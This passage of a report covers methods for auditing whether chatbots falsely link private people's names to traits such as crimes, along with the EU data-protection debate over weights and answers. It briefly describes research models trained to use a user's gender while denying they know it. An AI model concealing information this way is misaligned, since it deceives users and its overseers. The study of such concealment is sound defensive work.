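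For eye colour, name cues alone could explain the pattern, because blue eyes are much more common in some European countries than in others. As an invented example, suppose that 20 participants have Polish names and 12 of them have blue eyes, while 20 have Portuguese names and four of them have blue eyes. Everyone else has brown eyes. Without having learned anything about any of these people, a model that answers "blue" for every Polish name and "brown" for every Portuguese one would be right about 28 of the 40 (70%), including 12 of the 16 with blue eyes (75%).

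The sample suits such a strategy. About half the participants came from Portugal, Poland and Italy, and 92% of the main group were White, so hair and eye colour probably followed geography more closely than in a more mixed sample.

The prefixes can explain the results for lesbian and gay participants, but the names can't, because they hardly reveal sexual orientation. If a participant entered "lesbian", GPT-4o received sentences like "[name]'s orientation is le", and very few other orientations begin that way. LMP2 drew its 20 random prefixes from 235 pairs of letters, so "he", for "heterosexual", would be among them only about one time in 12.

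The problem is worse for eye colour because every random letter pair contains a vowel, so "bl", "br" and "gr" can come only from the participant's own answer. A blue-eyed participant's prompts contained "bl" in every paraphrase and never "br". GPT-4o could still have ignored the meaningless prefix and answered "brown", but the test strongly favoured "blue".

The results for other properties mostly fit this explanation. Random prefixes like "te" or "ba" also easily produce occupations, so the right one was hard to pick out, and accuracy was 7%. For anyone who weighs less than 100 kilograms, the first two digits are the whole answer, yet GPT-4o got only 24% of weights right, probably because random pairs of digits are plausible weights too. Handedness doesn't fit, because "ri" or "le" should have helped a good deal, but only one of 17 answers was right.

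The test of LMP2's method on well-known people also provides some evidence that the random prefixes did not give wrong values a serious chance. When the Llama model saw only prefixes of true values, 53.0% of the probe sentences produced a true value first. With 20 random prefixes added, the figure was 53.5%, whereas serious competition from wrong values should have lowered it.

The blue eyes are therefore poor evidence that GPT-4o had learned about these participants, but they don't prove that it hadn't. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) accept in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* that a correct output can't show whether a model memorised a record, inferred the trait or relied on what is common in the population.

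### A control that would decide

A better test would compare each participant with people whose names give the same hints. Let $a_i(v)$ be 1 if the model's top answer for person $i$'s name is $v$, and 0 otherwise. If $v_i$ is the person's true value and $M_i$ is a group of others with similar names, the knowledge specific to individuals is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a_i(v_i) - \frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{j \in M_i} a_j(v_i)\right]$$

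The first term is ordinary accuracy. The second is the accuracy the model would have if we replaced its answer about each person with the answer it gave for a similar name.

If the model answers "blue" for all 20 people with Polish names, it is right for 60% of them. Swapping the answers between people changes nothing, so the second term is also 60% and $D = 0$. If the model instead answers "blue" for 12 people and "brown" for eight, with only one mistake in each group, it is right for 90%. With swapped answers it would be right for only about 50%, so $D$ is about 0.4. That would be good evidence that the model had learned something about the individuals.

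The comparison must also control for the prefixes. The simplest way is to invent about 20 names for each participant that suggest the same sex and country as the real name, and to send them with the same prefixes that the participant's own answer produced. If GPT-4o completes "bl" as "blue" for all the invented names too, the participant's result isn't evidence of a learned association. Staufer and Morehouse can't add this control to their existing data, because they deliberately didn't store the participants' names. A new study should also use newer models, since the newest in their tests was GPT-5 and the participants used only GPT-4o.

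### Testing a false trait

Both tools test whether a model associates a person's name with true information. If a model had falsely linked Quennerby with arson, WikiMem would show only that his true value had not ranked first, which also happens when a model has learned nothing about him. To test for a false claim, an auditor has to enter the false value as the one to look for.

Using LMP2 in its present form to check whether a model falsely associates someone with a crime would prompt the model to make the accusation. All its probe sentences about convictions presuppose one, as in "[name] is found guilty of", and if a user entered "arson", it would add "ar" to the sentence. A model might well complete that as "arson" for anybody. A fair test would leave out the prefix and use sentences that allow an innocent answer.

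If the model's probabilities are available, the auditor can measure how well the false value fits the name, relative to some ordinary ones:

$$g(h) = \overline{\mathrm{NLL}}(h, \text{ordinary values}) - \mathrm{NLL}(h, \text{false value})$$

The name adds the same amount to both terms, so the auditor can compare $g$ between people. Suppose the false value is "arsonist" and 12 of 200 comparable names have a higher $g$ than Quennerby's. His $g$ is then somewhat unusual, but about one name in 17 would score as high by chance. If none of the 200 had a $g$ close to his, the link would be specific to his name, although, as with " petertodd", it might not come from any false text.

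The auditor should choose the claim before running the test. Someone who tested a name on all 243 WikiMem properties and reported every property where it ranked in the top 2% would expect about five hits by chance alone.

Namesakes complicate the choice of prompt. If another man named Torvald Quennerby has committed arson, a high $g$ may reflect a true association with him. Adding a town or an employer to the prompt can distinguish the two men, but Staufer and colleagues point out that the extra detail can steer the model towards a stereotype.

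An auditor who can't see the model's probabilities can only count answers, and rare ones are easy to miss. If a chatbot falsely calls Quennerby an arsonist in one answer out of 500, an auditor who asks 100 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it. The auditor would need about 23,000 answers about him, and another 23,000 about people with similar names, to show by the usual statistical standards that his rate is higher than a rate of one in 1,000 for those names.

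A data protection lawyer whom Staufer and Morehouse consulted also wanted an audit to record the date, the model version, the prompts, the number of attempts and how stable the result was.

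## Finding associations that direct questions miss

A chatbot may answer "Who is Torvald Quennerby?" with "I have no information about this person" and still link his name to arson. If an employer pastes in his job application and asks for a score from one to ten, that link could lower the score without the word "arson" appearing.

A person's name can affect the tone of what a model writes. *You are grounded!* (2020) found that the endings models wrote for "Donald is a" were often more negative than average. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) found that models that passed direct tests for bias still made stereotyped associations in indirect tests.

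Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, compared what models state about a surname with what they associate with it. The study asked eight models what sort of university and school people with certain Chilean surnames had attended. When the models were allowed to answer that a surname wasn't enough to tell, four always did. But when they had to divide 100 probability points among the possible answers, all eight gave more points to high-status answers for elite surnames than for rare surnames with no particular status.

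However, the association hardly affected decisions when the models scored invented candidates for jobs, fellowships and legal aid. Replacing a common surname with an elite one barely changed the scores in five models, and the other three showed no consistent advantage for elite surnames. An auditor who wants to know whether a name affects a judgement therefore has to test that judgement.

### Swapping the name

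The simplest way to find these associations is to give a model the same text under different names and compare the results. Wang and Song (2026) did this in *When the Text Is Silent* with 995 of the most-viewed people on English Wikipedia. They matched each famous name with up to four control names. One shared the first name, one the surname, one differed by a single small edit, and one was unrelated but suggested the same region and gender.

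In October 2026, Wang and Song gave each of three models 121,594 different prompts. They put every name into the same short texts about an ordinary person. The models had to label the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender from the text alone, or answer "cannot determine". Some texts contradicted the famous person's life, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others gave none of these details and mentioned only, say, that the person had joined a choir.

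When the text contradicted what a model had learned about the famous person, the model answered from the text. When the text didn't give an occupation, age or country, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered "cannot determine", but GPT-5.6 Luna often answered from memory. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's details for the famous name than for the unrelated control name.

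| Label | Normal instructions | Threat to remove inaccurate annotators | Bonus for specific answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 | 25.7 | 29.3 |
| Age bracket | 14.9 | 23.1 | 27.4 |
| Country | 6.8 | 16.6 | 14.6 |

Under normal instructions, 98.6% of the labels the model supplied were true of the famous person, so a fact-checker would have passed nearly all of them. Hiding the name, or reminding the model that the person might only share a name with someone famous, eliminated the effect.

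Gemini's ratings are more worrying for someone who relies on direct questions. When an application described only hobbies, a famous name raised Gemini's rating of the applicant's leadership by 0.28 points on a ten-point scale, from an average of 1.08. Gemini never supplied the famous person's occupation, so nobody could tell from its labels that the name had affected its rating. GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings rose by 0.22 points, but the increase was not statistically reliable in the data Wang and Song had set aside to confirm their findings.

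### From famous names to private ones

These results apply most directly to a private person who shares a famous person's full name. When given a description saying that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden, GPT-5.6 Luna classified her occupation as entertainment, and it would give the same label to a gardener with that name.

The results are much weaker evidence about other private people. Control names that shared only a first name or surname with a celebrity triggered no unsupported labels. Neither did the names of the 14 famous people whom GPT-5.6 Luna failed to recognise, but with so few names, a model that filled in occupations 17% of the time would still have a 7% chance of doing so for none of them. Wang and Song also counted only details that matched the famous person's real life, so their scoring would have missed an invented crime.

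No published study seems to have run this test on private people's own names. An auditor could run it on Quennerby's name by giving the model a note that he has joined a choir, then asking it to rate how suitable he is to hold the keys to the village hall. The note should say very little, because the models in Wang and Song's study followed the text whenever it contained relevant information. Abdullah X's profiles contained plenty of relevant evidence, which may be one reason the surnames hardly mattered.

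A change to almost any word can shift a score, so *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) compared name swaps with other swaps, such as "dedicated" for "committed". *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) warns that control names should be comparable as strings as well as in the gender or ethnicity they suggest. Quennerby's controls should therefore be rare surnames that the model splits into a similar number of tokens.

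Differences between names can be small or absent. *Prestige over merit* (2025) found that a model recommended rejecting identical manuscripts 1.7 percentage points less often when it was told who wrote them. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found no effect of author identity in two other models. If ratings for one name typically vary by about one point, an auditor needs about 200 ratings per name to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 points between two names' average ratings.

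### Reading what a name activates

An auditor with access to the model's weights can also examine its *activations*, the numbers it calculates at each layer as it processes a name. The auditor can train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from these numbers. For example, they could train one on the names of known offenders and other people, then apply it to Quennerby's name. They can also use a sparse autoencoder to list the features active at the end of his name.

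An active feature may have little effect on the output. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) found features in the small model GPT-2 that responded strongly to particular first names. The model's task was to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another. After Munigety removed 15 of these features at once, the model still preferred the right name in 98% of the sentences. Features more specific to one name also tended to influence the answer less.

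Researchers have also trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) taught several models about 100 invented people, each with six traits such as a country and a favourite food. They then gave these models only the words "My name is" and one of the names, and asked a second model, trained to read activations, about the person's traits. The second model was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for a model without that training.

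Asking the models directly worked much better in this experiment, since they answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly. Reading activations is more useful when a model doesn't reveal information it has learned. Karvonen and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to use a user's gender but deny having that information. One version of the reading model identified the gender 91% of the time, but a different training setting reduced this to 65%.

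The reading model can also produce false positives, because it has knowledge of its own. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, created the invented people on whom Karvonen and colleagues based their test. The reading model named the right country 72% of the time when a person's traits fitted the apparent origin of the name, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the traits. They then taught the reading model, but not the model under examination, about a set of invented people. The reading model still named the right favourite food 45% of the time. A reading model that had learned to link Quennerby with arson could therefore report that link in a model that didn't have it.

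*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents another method, which produces free-form descriptions of activations. According to Munigety's summary, some claims in these descriptions are verifiably false, and the broad themes are more reliable than the specific details. This is a problem for auditing a court reporter's name, because the descriptions would be less reliable about whether the model treats the reporter as an offender than about a harmless association with crime.

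To rule out such errors, an auditor should run the same analysis on control names, then suppress the suspicious feature and check whether the model's judgement of the person changes. None of these studies traced a false trait from a real private person's name to the model's output.

Chat services return text but not activations, so outsiders can run these tests only on models whose weights are public. Holmen, for example, could not have examined ChatGPT this way. Karvonen and colleagues could test Claude Haiku 3.5 because some of them worked at Anthropic.

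Outsiders can sometimes recover hidden information from output probabilities, if the service reveals them. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that answered "yes" to every question, but the margin between "yes" and "no" still distinguished true cases from false ones. Internal access still seems to reveal more. *Inside-Out* (2025) found that in three models, a method based on internal activity detected more factual knowledge than any method based on outputs, with an average relative gap of 40%.

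### Searching the training text

A few developers, including those of Pythia and OLMo, have published their models' training text. An auditor can search this text for a person's name and for exact phrases from a false answer. If a page calls Quennerby an arsonist, the model could have learned the claim there. However, exact matching misses nicknames, paraphrases and pages that identify him only as "the club's treasurer". It also returns pages about other people with the same name, and a phrase like "went to prison for arson" will appear on thousands of irrelevant pages.

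*Influence estimates* address a different problem, which is whether a document affected the output. They approximate how much the NLL of a false sentence $q$ would rise if developers had left document $z$ out of training:

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{NLL}(q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla \mathrm{NLL}(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathrm{NLL}(z)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training documents, and each $\nabla$ shows how the NLL changes with each weight. $H$ describes how sharply the training error curves as the weights change. The estimate is large when the weight changes that make the document more probable also make the false sentence more probable. $H$ has one row and one column for each of the model's weights, so researchers can only approximate it roughly.

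If the model had learned a false link between Quennerby and arson, the most influential training documents should include some that mention Quennerby or a similar name. If it had made up the arson, the most influential documents should be ordinary crime reports that make the same story more probable for any control name.

When the training text is secret, an outsider can try a *membership inference* test, which uses the model's probabilities to judge whether a particular document was in that text. These tests work badly on single documents. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that most do no better than chance when documents inside and outside the training text are otherwise comparable. Some tests that had seemed to work were detecting differences in date between the two groups instead.

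Rossi and colleagues avoid this problem by using random strings that already occur in web text, such as shortened web addresses and the *hashes* that software uses to identify files. Because they know how programs generate these strings, they can produce any number of new ones that could equally well have appeared. They compare each real string with 127 new ones, since a model trained on the real strings should tend to assign them higher probability. With 100 real strings per collection, the method identified every training collection they tested and produced no false positives.

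This method doesn't work for a person's name, because names don't come from a known random process, so nobody can generate alternatives that were equally likely to appear. Rossi and colleagues found that even generating strings in the wrong letter case caused false positives. Their method also needs many strings to be reliable, and a name is only one. A programmer whose web pages contain 100 hashes could use it to show that a model had trained on those pages, but not that the model had learned anything about the programmer, true or false.

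If a search finds no source, fabrication becomes more likely, but how much more depends on the quality of the search. Let $s$ be the probability, before the search, that a source exists, and $d$ the probability that the search would find it if it did. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that a source exists is

$$\frac{s(1-d)}{s(1-d) + 1 - s}$$

If a source for the claim is initially as likely to exist as not ($s = 0.5$), finding nothing in a search that would detect 80% of sources lowers the probability that one exists to 17%. Finding nothing in newspaper archives, where a search would detect only 30%, lowers it to 41%. Even proof that no source exists wouldn't show that the model's claim is a new random error each time. GPT-3's association of " petertodd" with villainy was a stable tendency in the weights, although nobody has found a text that called Todd a villain.

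### An audit for one person

An individual with no access to the weights or the training text can still run a careful audit:

1. Write down which false claims will count, including synonyms, before asking anything.
2. Ask open questions that don't mention the claim, in many different wordings and in every language people are likely to use. Start a new conversation each time, with the chatbot's memory turned off, so that earlier questions can't influence the answers.
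3. Add indirect tasks, such as a summary, a score and a recommendation based on a text that says almost nothing about the person.
4. Repeat the same prompts with matched control names. With 20 of them, the person's own name would come out worst by chance about one time in 21.
5. Run everything with web search on and off, and save any sources the chatbot cites.
6. Save every prompt and full answer with the date, the exact model version and the settings. The settings should include how much the model reasons before answering, since *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning can reduce some biases.

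Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, shows why the language and search settings need care. He asked four models with web search to recommend estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers. For the nine questions he asked in both English and a local language, the models named an individual in 36.7% of the English answers and 15.6% of the others, though the difference was not statistically conclusive. He requested a web search in all 2,400 calls, but 7.4% of the answers overall, and 22.8% of those from OpenAI's model, cited no sources. He also had to repeat his first 600 calls to OpenAI because the interface had silently ignored the request to search.

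The number of answers needed depends on how rare the false claim is. If it appears with probability $p$ in each answer, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent answers is $1-(1-p)^n$. For this to be at least 95%,

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing a false claim at least once, an auditor needs 299 answers if the claim appears 1% of the time, 59 if it appears 5% of the time, and 2,995 if it appears 0.1% of the time. If 299 answers contain no false claim, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero.

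Asking a question in different wordings is more useful than repeating the same one. Suppose only one wording in ten triggers the claim, and does so 10% of the time. An auditor who asks 299 times with one randomly chosen wording has about a 10% chance of finding the claim. Asking each of the ten wordings 30 times raises that chance to 96%. In Żatuchin's study, answers to the same prompt were so similar that his 2,400 answers provided only as much information as about 407 independent ones.

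The auditor needs 299 answers for each condition, so testing two languages with search both on and off takes 1,196 answers about the person, before any control names. To save effort, the auditor can leave most of the control questions until a false claim appears. The comparison should then use new answers for both the person and the controls, because the answers that raised the suspicion would bias the result. As a similar precaution, Wang and Song looked for patterns in 300 of their famous people, fixed their predictions, and then tested those predictions on the other 695.

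### The privacy cost

An audit discloses personal data to the company being audited, because the prompts contain the person's name and perhaps a town or employer. If the model runs a search, other companies may receive these details too. If the auditor asks directly about the false claim, the provider's records will contain hundreds of messages that put Quennerby's name next to "arson". If the provider trains on conversations, the audit could help create the association it was meant to detect. Adding that the accusation is false might not prevent this, since models in the *Negation Neglect* experiments learned false claims from documents full of warnings that the claims were false. Invented names are better controls than real ones, because questions about real people would expose them to the same risk.

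The person can reduce these risks by opting out of training where the service allows it, leaving out an address or date of birth, and asking about the accusation only if open questions and indirect tasks suggest a problem. Running an open model on their own computer keeps the data private, but the results apply only to that model.

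## The legal dispute over whether a false association is personal data

In the EU, a person who finds a false association would probably turn first to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers *personal data*, defined as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". People can use it against the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT.

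If a chatbot falsely calls Torvald Quennerby an arsonist, its answer could be personal data about him, and so could the model's weights. He can demand a change to the model itself if its weights are personal data. Having rights over only the answer would perhaps not let him change the model, which will generate later answers.

### Do the weights contain personal data?

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in July 2024 that language models don't store personal data. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (HmbBfDI, 2024) bases the argument on tokens, the fragments into which text is split for a model. A model receives the name "Mia Müller" as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". It learns that "Mü" is often followed by "ller", and in other contexts by "he", as in "Mühe", the German word for effort. In HmbBfDI's view, training turns text about people into general patterns like these,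 and the connection to any particular person is lost.

HmbBfDI then compared tokens with items from the EU Court of Justice's rulings on personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of these can point to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. A fragment like "ller" doesn't, and HmbBfDI argued that a statistical relation between fragments doesn't either. HmbBfDI cites October 2023 guidance in which Denmark's authority reached the same conclusion. The Danish authority compared a model to a statistical report, which is produced from personal data but contains only conclusions and aggregated figures.

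Researchers have extracted training text from models, including information about people, but HmbBfDI doubted that this changes the legal position. A model's output can match its training text by coincidence, and an outsider can't rule that out without seeing the text. Under the Court's rulings, a method of identifying someone doesn't count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort, and HmbBfDI thought that extraction attacks might be both. One research team paid only $200 for its queries, but HmbBfDI replied that this figure left out the expertise, the time and the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

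The technical part of this argument is weak. The research on recall showed that a model combines the pieces of a name and then adds attributes of that person, so it learns more than which fragment follows which. Extraction also doesn't always require an attack. Staufer and Morehouse got mostly correct dates of birth for famous people from GPT-4o without access to its training text. HmbBfDI's position is more plausible for private people, whose dates of birth GPT-4o rarely got right.

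The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, rejected the general claim that weights contain no personal data. In EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December at the Irish authority's request, it reasoned that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even when the weights look nothing like the original text. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

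- that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
- that anyone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident

Authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from the model, including the cost and time involved. They may therefore judge a public model more strictly than one that only a company's employees can use. The developer must document its claim that the model is anonymous, and passing tests against known attacks shows only that the model resists those attacks.

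The EDPB applies this standard to every person in the training data. Suppose a model learned from text about 10 million people, and users can easily obtain personal data about 100 of them. The risk is one in 100,000 for someone chosen at random but high for those 100, so the model isn't anonymous. But Quennerby couldn't conclude from this that the weights contain anything about him.

The EDPB's opinion carries more weight than HmbBfDI's discussion paper, because national authorities should take "utmost account" of the opinion, while HmbBfDI published its paper to encourage debate. Neither document settles the question for a court, and the Court of Justice had not ruled on it when HmbBfDI wrote. Germany's federal authority, BfDI, also seems closer to the EDPB's position. When it opened a consultation on AI models, it stated that they can reproduce personal information from their training data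 verbatim (BfDI, 2025).

The law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a position between those of the HmbBfDI and the EDPB. In its view, a model contains only the few pieces of personal data it memorised because they occurred often in the training text, and only someone with the right prompt can retrieve them. One therefore has to ask, for each application, whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt. For a false claim about a named person, that likelihood shouldn't be hard to show, because the prompt may be as simple as "Who is Torvald Quennerby?"

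### Why the origin of the trait matters

HmbBfDI holds that a model's weights contain no personal data, so the origin of a false trait doesn't change their status. The origin matters a good deal for VISCHER and the EDPB. Neither uses the terms "memorised", "inferred from the name" and "fabricated", so the table applies their reasoning to Quennerby's case.

| False trait | Do the weights contain it as personal data? VISCHER | EDPB |
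|---|---|---|
| Memorised: the model links him with arson because he reported on a trial | Yes, if someone is likely to use the right prompt | Yes, if someone is reasonably likely to obtain it |
| Inferred from the name: the model calls him Norwegian, as it would any Torvald | No | Unclear, because the pattern isn't specific to him |
| Fabricated, and the training text mentions him | No | Possibly, because the answer relates to someone in the training data |
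| Fabricated, and the training text never mentions him | No | No, because the test covers only people in the training data |

A memorised link can be personal data even if it is wrong. The EDPB expressly included data that are inaccurate because the model inferred them statistically. This would probably also cover a case like " petertodd", even though nobody has found a text that made the claim.

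The last row is a problem for private individuals, because the less a model has learned about someone, the more likely it is to invent a trait and the weaker that person's claim on the weights. The EDPB's test would cover Holmen if his name appeared in a sports club's newsletter, but if it appeared nowhere, he would have to base his claim on the model's answer.

### Is a false answer personal data?

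There is less disagreement about a chatbot's answers. HmbBfDI concludes that a person who enters their own name into a company's chatbot and gets incorrect information can demand access to the input and output. They can also have the data corrected and, where the conditions are met, erased.

A statement about a person is normally personal data even if it is false. In its 2017 ruling on exam answers, the Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments count as well as facts, as long as their content, purpose or effect links them to a person. A right to correct inaccurate personal data would make no sense if inaccurate information fell outside the definition. The legal scholar Ruschemeier, in *Generative AI and Data Protection*, argues that incorrect information about people violates their rights, just as correct information they want to keep private does. She also notes that a model's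 output can concern people who were not in its training data, so an answer about them could be personal data even if nothing in the model's weights is.

noyb's complaint for Holmen relies on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR. Personal data must be accurate, and the controller must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The answer gave Holmen's full name and some true details of his life, so it related to an identifiable man, and it was false. On this argument it doesn't matter whether the model had learned the story or invented it.

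ChatGPT displays a warning that it can make mistakes. noyb rejects this as a defence, arguing that a company can't spread false information about someone and then add a small notice that it may be untrue. The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce said in its May 2024 report that such warnings help users avoid misunderstandings but aren't enough to comply with the accuracy principle.

OpenAI could still reply that accuracy under the GDPR depends on the purpose of the processing, and that a chatbot's purpose is to generate plausible text. That argument would be reasonable for a short story, but it is much less convincing for a product that millions of people use to look things up.

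Jansen and Meyerdierks (2026) argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that an invented statement about an identifiable person may or may not be personal data, depending on whether it appears factual or fictional. If a user asks for a crime novel in which Torvald Quennerby burns down a boathouse, the resulting chapter might not be personal data about the real Quennerby under their approach. If the user instead asks who Quennerby is and the chatbot replies that a court convicted him of arson in 2009, the answer appears factual.

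The answer about Holmen would easily pass this test, since it looked like a news summary, with a date, a place and a prison sentence. The test is harder to apply when the same text looks different to different readers. A user who asked for a story knows that it is fiction, but someone who later sees a screenshot of one paragraph may not. Providers would also have a reason to argue that their standard warning makes every answer look less factual. If courts accepted that argument, the warning could stop the accuracy principle from applying at all, even though it isn't enough to satisfy the principle.

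It might be simpler to treat both texts as personal data and to consider that the novel is fiction when judging its accuracy. The novel is not a claim about the real Quennerby's past, so it may not be inaccurate. He could still object to it on other grounds, for example if the user published it to humiliate him.

Jansen and Meyerdierks define hallucinations as newly generated false information rather than reproductions of incorrect training data, and call them an inherent feature of language models. They cite Kalai and colleagues, who reject the idea that these errors are inevitable. Jansen and Meyerdierks's definition also leaves out false associations that a model learns from its training text. If a model calls a court reporter a criminal because his name appeared beside descriptions of crimes, it is partly reproducing a pattern in that text, so the argument that the trait is newly invented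 doesn't apply.

### Four rights and what a provider would have to do

Under the right of access in Article 15, Quennerby can ask whether a provider processes personal data about him, and can demand a copy of it and any available information about its source. In HmbBfDI's view, the provider would have to search its stored inputs and outputs. HmbBfDI also accepts that people have rights over the training process, so the search should also cover any training text the provider still holds.

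If the weights contain personal data too, the provider's task is harder because they hold no entry about Quennerby that it could copy. It would have to test what the model associates with his name, using comparisons like those in WikiMem. In practice, people have struggled to get even a basic reply. Ruschemeier reports that when noyb's founder, Max Schrems, found false information about himself in ChatGPT, OpenAI did not answer the request to disclose what data it processed.

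If a provider stores nothing about a person, it can truthfully answer his request for his data by saying it has none, even though its chatbot may later call him an arsonist. The false answer may instead be stored in another user's conversation, in which case the provider has to find it and consider that user's privacy before handing over a copy.

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to rectification, which means having inaccurate personal data corrected. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued that developers can't adjust specific weights without risking the functionality of the whole model, though engineers have since continued to work on such changes. A stored answer can be corrected, but the correction doesn't affect the next answer the model generates.

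A provider can't correct a fabricated trait by replacing a wrong entry, because no such entry exists. It could give the chatbot a true biography, but a man with no public profile would then have to tell the company about his job and family to stop the chatbot from inventing details. He may reasonably want the chatbot to say nothing about him.

Article 17 requires erasure only on certain grounds, such as when the controller no longer needs the data, has processed them unlawfully, or has to stop after an objection, and inaccuracy is not one of those grounds. Quennerby could argue that processing false data about him is unlawful because it breaches the accuracy principle, which itself refers to erasure.

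The EDPB confirmed that people can request deletion of unlawfully processed data, and that authorities can order deletion even if nobody has requested it. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority could fine the developer, order it to erase part or all of the training data, or order it to delete the model. The authority has to consider how serious the breach is, how much personal data is involved, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. An authority seems very unlikely to order a company to delete a whole model over one false claim about one man.

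The EDPB also listed voluntary measures to limit the effect of a developer's processing. The developer could accept erasure requests even when none of the legal grounds applies. It could also let people report personal data that a model seems to have memorised, and how to reproduce the output, so that the developer can assess ways to remove the data. A careful audit would produce the prompts and answers that such a report needs. But if the model invented the trait, the developer may find nothing to erase.

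Developers usually justify training on scraped text by their *legitimate interest*, a legal basis that doesn't require consent but requires them to weigh that interest against people's rights. The EDPB confirmed that people can then object under Article 21. They have to give reasons that relate to their own situation, and a model's false claim that they were convicted of murder would be a strong one. The controller must then stop processing their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

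If Quennerby objects to training, the developer could filter his name out of the text for its next model. The EDPB suggested opt-out lists for web scraping, where people give details that identify them on particular websites. Filtering might prevent the next model from learning a wrong link, but it can't correct an existing model. It might also leave the next model with less true information about him, so that more of its output about him is guesswork.

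Torvald Quennerby could instead object to the chatbot producing statements about him. This version of the right is more useful against invented claims because it concerns what the provider does with his name when someone types it, so it doesn't depend on stored data. To comply, the provider would probably have to block some answers, and would have to keep his name on a list to recognise it. The block could also stop correct answers about other people with the same name.

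The accuracy principle may help more than any of these rights when nothing is stored. It requires the controller to take reasonable steps to keep the personal data it processes accurate, including when it generates new answers, and anyone affected by a breach can complain to an authority. HmbBfDI holds that the principle doesn't apply to the model itself. But if answers are personal data, a provider that knows its chatbot keeps falsely linking someone to the same crime can hardly claim that it took every reasonable step by deleting the old conversations.

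### Delisting a search result

Europeans already have a right to ask search engines to remove some harmful results for their own names. In the 2014 *Google Spain* case, a man objected that a search for his name led to old newspaper notices about the auction of his property over debts. The Court of Justice held that a search engine may have to remove such links from the results for a person's name, even if the newspaper published the notices lawfully and keeps them online. The search engine has to weigh the person's rights against the public's interest in the information. People can still find the page with other search terms.

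Under a 2022 ruling, a person who claims that a page is false has to show that the information, or at least a significant part of it, is manifestly inaccurate, using evidence they can reasonably be expected to provide. They don't need to win a case against the publisher first.

Delisting works because the target is easy to identify. The person names a link, and the search engine's operator reviews the page and can stop showing the link for that name without changing the rest of the index. When a chatbot answers from its weights, there is no link to remove. The wording may also change each time, so the provider would have to recognise the accusation however it is phrased.

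The comparison with search-engine delisting is closer when a chatbot searches the web before it answers. If it bases a claim about Quennerby on a false page, he could ask the provider not to use that page for questions about him. Delisting would still have helped Bernklau and Holmen little. Bernklau's court reports were accurate and he wrote them himself, so removing them from results for his name would have hidden his own work to prevent a misreading. Nobody has found a page about Holmen that could be delisted.

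In August 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a "very large search engine" under the Digital Services Act. Heute's *EU greift durch* (2026) reported that OpenAI had to comply with stricter rules by the end of November. The Act applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, including risks to privacy and data protection, and pay for independent audits.

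Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act gives Quennerby no new right to have an answer about him removed. Delisting comes from data protection law, which the Act leaves unchanged, and a search engine under one law doesn't necessarily face the same consequences under the other. The classification may help him indirectly. OpenAI could hardly assess privacy risks seriously without considering false accusations against private people, though an obligation to reduce risks across a whole service doesn't guarantee that one person's complaint succeeds. A lawyer could also cite the classification when arguing that courts should apply the delisting rulings to ChatGPT.

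### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU is also negotiating changes to the GDPR. The Commission proposed them in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. A note from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, describes the two main provisions on AI. The first, Article 88c, would allow companies to rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when they develop and operate AI systems. The second would add an exception to the ban on processing particularly sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

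The Commission's version of Article 88c had safeguards, including an unconditional right to object. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal data for a company with no realistic means of identifying the person it describes. This could have given developers another argument that model weights contain no personal data.

The national governments' position on Article 88c changed during 2026. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, their draft of 15 April explicitly opposed it. In September, noyb published a leaked draft from the Irish Presidency, which was leading the negotiations. The draft supported such a provision, and noyb also published a similar German proposal. On 21 October, the governments agreed on a joint position that includes the provision as Article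 88bis.

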